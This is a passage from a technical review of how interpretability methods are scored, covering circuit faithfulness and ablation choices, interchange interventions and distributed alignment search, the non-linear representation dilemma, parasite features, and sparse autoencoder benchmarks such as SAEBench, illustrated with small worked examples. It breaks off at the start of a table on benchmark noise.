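Large models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling from corrupted prompts to find circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions. When tested with mean ablation instead, a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had an accuracy of 0.92, but a circuit of the same size in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the refusal gap when counterfactual signals were patched in, but pushed the model towards complying under hard ablation.

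What a circuit's score measures depends partly on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding whether to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose the name. They found the same dependence in small compiled networks with known mechanisms. The choice of donor matters too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a task in which each prompt and its donor use the same variable name. Swapping signals within a pair leaves the name intact, so the test misses the components that copy it. The researchers therefore chose mean ablation, although resampling made it easier to get good scores.

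### What happened to the 87% score

Miller and colleagues re-scored the indirect-object circuit in 2024. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means lowered it, as did ablating every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of methods. Ablating edges at the specified positions most closely matches the original claim, and its median score was well above 100%.

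Even details of the original method affected the score. Computing the mean from more reference sentences steadily raised it. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that introduced the two names in one order than in the other. Averaging the ratios instead of dividing the averages raised the score further.

The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst case, because very high scores can offset very low ones and produce a good average.

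Resampling can introduce a wrong answer, as it did for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's activations with their means gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing among the three possible sports. Resampling gave 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because each donor prompt named an athlete who played a different sport from the original athlete. The circuit's discoverers were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the low score did not refute them.

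### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so a score could be too high or too low and still be useful if it ranked them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit has an obvious advantage.

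Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, F, was the negative of the KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, so higher was better. Held-out behaviour, Q, was the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the intact model, on 100 different prompts. (For one task, called Greater-Than, Q was the share of correct answers.) The researchers always computed Q by resampling, with three donors for each prompt, but they computed F by resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn. A pair is misranked if

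Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In other words, the circuit W that reproduces the model's behaviour less well gets the higher faithfulness score.

The study used four language-model tasks with previously published circuits and ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers with known mechanisms. One experiment edited these reference circuits by swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. Another ran four automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Running each method 30 times on each task produced 1,680 circuits.

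| Pairs of circuits | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Discovered, four language-model tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Discovered, ten InterpBench tasks | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs that a score misranked. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than one earlier in the sentence. Ranking edited circuits by zero ablation was no better than chance on this task. For circuits discovered on the language-model tasks, resampling misranked from 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

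On InterpBench, misranking rates for edited circuits ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% under resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% under zero ablation. An ablation could rank the known mechanism correctly and still misrank other circuits. On one task, no ablation wrongly ranked an edited circuit above the reference, but zero ablation misranked 18.2% of the pairs of edited circuits. Changing the formula made little difference for discovered language-model circuits under resampling, where logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, probability difference 17.6% and KL 18.0%.

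Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion, meaning that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least 0.5 percentage points. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and recomputed faithfulness. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

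This shows that the rankings are sensitive to context, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the errors. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of 50 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Requiring success on held-out prompts rules out changes that work only on particular sentences, but it does not show that the intact signals were special. They did not run matched random controls, and the experiment does not show how often the same procedure would reverse a correct ranking.

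### Is the yardstick neutral?

Q itself uses resampling, so it favors faithfulness scores that are also based on resampling. In the XOR network, h2 is the better circuit when judged by resampling and h1 is better when judged by zero ablation, so each method misranks the pair by the other's standard. The contrast between 4.4% and 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that the two methods disagree, but does not by itself show which is right.

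Geng and colleagues defend Q by pointing out that the InterpBench reference circuits score between 97.3% and 100% on it, and that scores generally fall as they swap out more of a reference circuit. This is good evidence when the differences are large. For Greater-Than, the published circuit scored 99.7%, while circuits with half of its connections swapped out averaged 55.7%. Zero ablation still rated the damaged circuit as more faithful than the published one in 26 of 30 comparisons. That is hard to dismiss as a difference of convention. However, the original researchers had also used resampling to study this circuit, so it may lack connections that zero ablation requires.

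InterpBench avoids that objection because its mechanisms are known in advance. On one of its tasks, zero ablation misranked the reference and an edited circuit in 72% of comparisons, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score scored 61 points lower on Q on average. There is therefore a strong case against ranking circuits by zero ablation on some tasks. Q is less convincing on the Python documentation task, where even the published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time.

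Both scores used resampling, so the range of 13.2% to 24.4% does not come from a difference between ablation methods. But most of the misranked pairs differed little in behaviour. Their median gap in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 pairs had a gap of at least 5 points. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. A circuit with 98% agreement would have a standard error of about 0.8 points even if all 300 answers were independent, so some of the misrankings may reflect chance differences in Q.

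Others may arise because KL responds to every change in the probabilities, whereas Q changes only when the top answer does. Neither score directly tests mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering how the model reaches them.

### Errors that cancel

Automated pruning can also produce a misleading score. A pruning method searches a huge number of component combinations for the smallest circuit that performs well. In 2026, interpretability researchers argued that such a search can find components whose removal causes large errors that happen to cancel out. The resulting circuit performs well even though it leaves out much of what the network was doing.

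The XOR network can show how. Add two units to it:

a = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of 3
b = ReLU(2·x1 − 1), with an outgoing weight of −3

Both units are 0 when x1 is 0 and 1 when x1 is 1. Their contributions cancel on all four inputs, so removing both leaves every output unchanged and the circuit of h1 and h2 gets a perfect score. But removing only a lowers the output by 3 whenever x1 is 1. The cancellation also depends on the test inputs. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, the full network outputs 2, while the circuit outputs 0.5.

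Comparing a circuit with random ones does not necessarily reveal whether it relies on cancelling errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies how circuits vary across samples of prompts, compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100. This shows that the connections were not an arbitrary selection. However, a circuit that a search has tuned to exploit cancelling errors should also beat random ones.

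The proposed remedy is to remove the supposedly unimportant components in many different combinations instead of all at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method that splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. For each input, a second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or scaled down. The model's output should hardly change, whatever the combination.

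Stochastic ablation draws the multipliers at random, while adversarial ablation searches for the combination that increases the error most. In the XOR example, removing a and b together gives a mean squared error of 0. Multiplying each by an independent random number between 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.75, and the worst case, keeping one and removing the other, gives 4.5. Either test would show that the two units affect the output.

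Testing combinations also rules out a more extreme kind of false explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for every training example, each reproducing the model's output on that example alone. Keeping the right component and removing all the others would give a perfect score, although the components amount to a lookup table. The table fails when some of the other components are left on, because they interfere with the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that earlier methods for learning which parts to keep are unlikely to find faithful circuits, because they test only one pattern of removal.

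Their own method passes the random test much more comfortably than the adversarial one. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, whose average prediction loss was 2.71. With random multipliers the loss was 2.84. When they searched for damaging combinations instead, the KL divergence from the original model depended on how long they searched:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
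|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they do not want to require it against every combination, because an adversary can add up small amounts of random interference from parts the model is barely using and so reject a description that is accurate for almost every purpose. They have no fully satisfactory rule for how much robustness to demand. They suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and checking that the description still holds under those.

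## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states

Ablation can show that a network needs h2 for XOR, but not that h2 detects when both inputs are 1. To test a claim about what a component computes, researchers can give it the value it would have for a different input and check whether the network's output changes as the claim predicts. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, a simple algorithm is an accurate simplification of a network when changing corresponding parts of the two has matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) restates many other interpretability methods in the same terms, including ablation and circuit analysis.

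### Interchange interventions

One description of the XOR network is "OR and not AND":

A = x1 AND x2
O = x1 OR x2
answer = O AND (NOT A)

A and O are the algorithm's intermediate variables. Suppose someone claims that h2 holds A. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, tests this in four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give A the value it has for the source. The result is the predicted answer.
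3. Run the network on the base, but give h2 the value it has for the source.
4. Check whether the network's answer matches the prediction.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the algorithm has O = 1 from the base and A = 1 from the source, so the predicted answer is 0. In the network, h1 is 1 from the base and h2 is 1 from the source. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives the answer 0, so the network and the algorithm agree on this pair.

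The same pair refutes the claim that h1 holds A. The network now takes h1 = 2 from the source and keeps h2 = 0 from the base. Its output is 2 and its answer is 1, but the prediction is still 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that match:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they differ. The XOR network has four possible bases and four possible sources, so N is 16.

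| Unit swapped as A | Matches, all 16 pairs | Matches, the 5 pairs where the swap should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | 16 | 5 |
| h1 | 6 | 0 |
| h3, the idle unit | 11 | 0 |

Swapping the idle unit's state never changes the model's answer, so the answer matches the algorithm's prediction whenever the algorithm predicts no change. These matches alone give the unit an IIA of 69%. An IIA score therefore means little until researchers know what a component with no effect would score on the same pairs.

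### Learning where a variable is

Trained networks often spread a variable over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND after rotating its inputs by 20°:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The proposed algorithm copies x1 and x2 into two variables and then takes their AND. The network's answer is 1 if its output is above 0, and 0 otherwise. To test whether h1 stands for the copy of x1, we run the network on a base input, replace h1 with its value from a source input, and compare the answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The answers match for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The exception is the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1). The algorithm predicts 1 because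 both of its variables are 1 after the swap, but the network combines h1 = 0.60 from the source with h2 = 0.94 from the base and outputs −0.26, so its answer is 0.

Rotating the axes back by 20° gives new coordinates that match the variables exactly:

y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 = x1
y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 = x2

If researchers swap y1 instead of h1 and then rotate back, all 16 pairs match. The alignment map is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, in this case a rotation.

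Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a suitable rotation by training. The researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates, k, each variable gets. They use the algorithm to label many base–source pairs with predicted answers. For each pair, they rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and run the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed. When k is 1, the swap has a simple form:

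h′ = h_base + (v·(h_source − h_base)) v

Here v is a unit vector. The swap moves the base along v until its component along v equals the source's.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a network with three hidden layers to solve the task perfectly, and compared three algorithms that also solve it. The results below are for 16 units per layer and 8 coordinates per intervention. Guessing would score about 50%.

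| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. Still, the difference between the algorithms is large, and no alignment with whole units exceeded 73%. The first layer appears to hold the two comparisons in a form that only a rotation reveals.

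A variable can get a perfect score even when the model doesn't store it. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. A variable for whether one word implies the other reached an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split the same coordinates into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The coordinates therefore stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The same check on hierarchical equality gave 51%, which supports the view that the network there had stored the comparison itself.

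As a control, distributed alignment search (DAS) was run on untrained networks. When the hidden layer was small, the search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above chance. It could raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a larger random network has more accidental structure to exploit.

### When the alignment map can be anything

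Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. A map always exists that makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
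- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. For instance, they show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

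The XOR network with the idle unit h3 = ReLU(x1) shows how a map can do this. A rival algorithm copies x1 into a variable and answers 1 if the copy differs from x2. The network works differently, since its output ignores h3 and depends only on the count and the "both" signal. But with h3 included, the four inputs produce four different hidden states, so a map can act as a lookup table. It translates each state into the input that produced it, replaces x1 with the source's value, and looks up the hidden state for the new input. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), the new input is (1, 1), the map writes in the state (2, 1, 1), and the network outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs match because the map itself resets h1 and h2 to values that produce the algorithm's answer.

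No linear map can achieve this. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so after a linear swap it is one number that depends on the source plus another that depends on the base. A threshold on such a sum cannot compute whether the source's x1 differs from the base's x2, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore lets it reject the rival algorithm.

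A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical-equality experiments with three kinds of map: single units, rotation-like linear maps, and reversible neural networks. With linear maps, IIA fell in the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With reversible networks, it was close to perfect in every layer for both algorithms that compare pairs, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to reversible networks that were too small.

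They then applied the most complex maps to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. The best of five runs still exceeded 80%.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect-object identification, and the algorithm's only variable was whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained each map on a million interventions. IIA reached 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

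### Restricting the map or changing the test

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm. They have no agreed rule for choosing a level of complexity in between, either for these maps or for probes.

Linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one in networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task used three variables, a, b and c, each true when a pair of objects matches. The formulas (a AND b) OR (b AND c) and b AND (a OR c) always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the steps of the first formula and another to use those of the second. They chose input pairs for which the predicted answer changed half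 the time, so a component with no effect would score about 50%. In the layer trained to hold the intermediate variables, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

This is good evidence for linear maps in networks trained to keep variables in separate units, but weaker evidence about networks that develop their own encodings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, so a linear test could miss a real variable in such networks.

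Their main reply to the theorem concerns generalisation. If the only aim is to describe one network's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, they think a perfect match is almost all one could ask for. But researchers usually want to know what the network will do on other inputs. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and the explanation is that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An alignment map supports such predictions only if it follows the way the system encodes its inputs.

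The Pythia experiments include a test of this kind. In the main results, training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps that scored perfectly on random models had apparently memorised something about particular names.

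Testing a map on new examples of the same kind is not enough to show that a network implements the proposed algorithm. The hierarchical-equality inputs were lists of random real numbers, so the test inputs were almost certainly all new, yet maps for untrained networks still scored above 80%. The names test was harder because it removed a regularity that the map could use. Geiger and colleagues also state that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem proves exist. This is consistent with the results for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not with those for the algorithms on which reversible-network maps scored almost perfectly.

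### Illusions with linear maps

Restricting the map to rotations does not remove every false positive. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap combines a direction that carries information the network ignores with a dormant direction that would affect the output but normally stays constant.

The XOR network can reproduce it with one more unit, h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), which is 0 on all four inputs and has an outgoing weight of 2. We use only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), on which the correct answer equals x1, and swap along the direction halfway between h3 and h4.

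| Base | Source | h3 after swap | h4 after swap | Output | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs with identical inputs also match, so IIA is 100%. In normal operation, the answer comes from h1, so this score is misleading evidence that the network reads x1 from this direction. Swapping h3 alone changes nothing because the output does not depend on it, and swapping h4 alone changes nothing because it is 0 for both inputs. The diagonal swap turns a difference in h3 into activity in h4. One of the resulting values, −0.5, is impossible for a ReLU unit.

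Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they exploit the part of activation space that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that a genuine representation can also lie partly in that space. The direction halfway between h1 and h3 is an example. Swapping along it from (1, 0) into (0, 0) sets both units to 1, which is exactly the network's normal state for (1, 0), even though half of the direction lies in the part that later layers ignore. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

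Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with ignored directions is too crude a test. But using the diagonal between h3 and h4 still leads to a false description of the network, so researchers need another way to identify such cases.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader class of false positives that does not require a dormant direction. They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing weights, the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

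A linear map can nevertheless make it look as if gender controls the number of the verb. Let g be the gender neuron, and let n be the model's activation along its number direction, negative for singular and positive for plural. Suppose that "the man" gives g = −1 and n = −1, and "the woman" gives g = 1 and n = −1. The map uses the coordinates

y1 = g
y2 = n − g

For "the man", y1 is −1 and y2 is 0. Replacing y1 with the value for "the woman" and translating back gives g = 1 and n = y1 + y2 = 1. The model now ranks "are" above "is", although it never uses the gender neuron.

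A parasite feature links a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which changes the output. The two directions may be unrelated in the model's own computation. Unlike the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, the steering direction can be one the model regularly uses, such as the direction for grammatical number that it uses with plural subjects. The altered activations can therefore look normal. The discriminative direction can also carry information that the model uses for another task.

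Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can create such a link whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Rotations need a wider separation because they cannot amplify a difference. In the example, a rotation that swaps along the diagonal between g and n moves n only from −1 to 0, too little to make the verb plural.

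They then looked for parasites in ordinary models, without adding neurons. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation: after rotating, it could apply a further linear transformation to two coordinates. In the agreement task, masculine subjects had to take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The researchers trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. The map gave gender strong control over the verb in Pythia-1B, more than a plain rotation did. They repeated the test on two other models, measuring how much a swap raised the odds of the target verb form. At the best layer, the average effect was roughly as follows:

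| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 times | 17 times |
| GPT-2 medium | 13 times | 12 times |

The result for GPT-2 medium suggests that standard DAS may find parasites too, although Sutter and colleagues leave the cause open.

The second experiment tested a plausible claim, unlike the claim that gender determines whether a verb is plural. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark includes the hypothesis that it might use a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the variable exists, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map appeared to find one.

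The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, it succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 3, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry to change the answer by 10.

Removing the two-dimensional space that the map had found reduced accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported spread of 0.13 points. The model may depend slightly on the space, but it does not need it for most sums. This result alone would not prove that the space was unused, because Llama might have backups like GPT-2's. The absurd alternatives are stronger evidence against this map, but they are not evidence against the carry variable itself, which Llama could encode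 non-linearly.

Plotting the two coordinates can also help identify a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the two parasitic cases, the groups separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

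### What a high IIA establishes

A high IIA shows that, for inputs like those tested, swapping the chosen part of a network changes its answer as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues are willing to count even an unrestricted match as a minimal kind of implementation, because it provides this form of control. But a high IIA does not show that the network follows the algorithm when nobody intervenes. For example, an experimenter can control the verb through the gender neuron, but the network does not use the neuron this way on ordinary sentences. A perfect score also does not rule out other algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

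A low IIA is also ambiguous, because the variable may be absent, the map may be too simple, or the search may have failed. In one of the 2025 experiments on a randomly initialised Pythia model, the training loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed.

Predicting new behaviour is a more demanding test, because the predictions can fail in ways that the search could not have corrected. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the models judged whether a price was between two others, and the altered versions gave the prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The located variables helped predict the models'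 behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail.

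## Scoring sparse autoencoders and other replacement models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features in a network, whereas an interchange intervention tests a variable that a researcher has already thought of. The SAE learns to reconstruct the network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's own features. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores.

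### The basic scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each entry of h is called a latent. The first line, the encoder, determines which latents are active. The second line, the decoder, adds up one direction per active latent, taken from the columns of W_D. Training minimises

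‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own.

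Three scores describe the result.

**L0** is the average number of active latents per token. An SAE for a model with 2,304 numbers in each activation might have 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 200.

**Explained variance** has the same form as R²:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from x̄, and the reconstructions miss them by an average squared distance of 2, the score is 0.8.

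**Loss recovered** tests the reconstruction inside the model. Let H be the model's normal loss at predicting the next token, H* its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace x:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

If a model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 10 when those activations are ablated, the SAE recovers 96% of the loss increase caused by ablation. As with circuits, the score depends on the baseline. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would recover 88%.

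The error term, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE misses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes how circuits built from SAE features include this term as an "error node". Whatever passes through that node remains unexplained.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose a network represents any mammal by a direction m, and adds a perpendicular direction p when the mammal is a pig. Both have length 1, and half of the mammals in the text are pigs. Two dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly:

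| Dictionary | Active for a pig | Active for another mammal | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" (m) and "pig" (p) | Both | "Mammal" | 1.5 |
| "Mammal except pig" (m) and "pig" (m + p) | "Pig" | "Mammal except pig" | 1 |

The second dictionary is sparser and has a lower training loss, because the activations for a pig sum to √2 instead of 2. But it has no latent for mammals in general. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. In real SAEs it can be erratic. For example, a latent for words starting with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them. In the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own latent, with perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1.

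In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations also recover the features that generated them. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though its explained variance was still around 0.67.

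Very different dictionaries can therefore have the same reconstruction score. The features in this experiment were independent of one another, unlike those of a language model, and SAEs trained on real activations often explain more variance. But the experiment posed an easier problem, which should have made recovery more likely.

### What the SAEBench tests measure

SAEBench supplements reconstruction scores with tests of what the latents do. Five of them try to measure general quality.

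| Test | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Texts with labels, such as positive and negative reviews | Accuracy of a probe that sees only the k most relevant latents |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Biographies labelled by profession, and a probe for each profession | Accuracy lost by the target profession's probe after an ablation, minus the average loss for the other probes |
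| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A probe trained on data in which, for example, profession and gender always go together | Share of the resulting accuracy gap that ablating gender latents closes |
| Automated interpretation | Texts on which a latent is active | Accuracy of a language model that predicts the latent's activity from a written description |
| RAVEL | Facts about entities, such as the country and language of Paris | Average of success at changing one attribute and success at leaving the others alone |

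Sparse probing averages each latent over the tokens of a text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two labels, and trains a probe on them. The standard version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and chooses the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation.

TPP and SCR both ablate latents by setting them to zero. In TPP, if ablating the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 4, the score is 0.16. In SCR, a probe is trained to recognise a profession from examples in which gender alone reveals the profession. Suppose this biased probe is 60% accurate on balanced data, and a probe trained on balanced data is 95% accurate. If ablating the latents most associated with gender raises the biased probe's accuracy to 70%, the score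 is 10/35, or 0.29. The number of ablated latents, N, can range from 2 to 500.

In automated interpretation, one language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, always answering "no" scores 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only 0.09 above that baseline.

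RAVEL edits the model with an interchange intervention, copying selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and putting the decoded result back into the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The disentanglement score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. A supervised method that also learns where to intervene scored 0.87.

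Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that different metrics often ranked them differently. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at the usual sparsity levels. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation, but made most designs worse at isolating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the scores into one number because any choice of weighting would be arbitrary.

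### Auditing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), by a co-author of SAEBench, examined how noisy SAEBench's tests are, how they behave during training and how well they agree with a known ground truth.

**Repeat noise.** Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and was trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Relative noise is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean.

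| Test | Mean score | Relative noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
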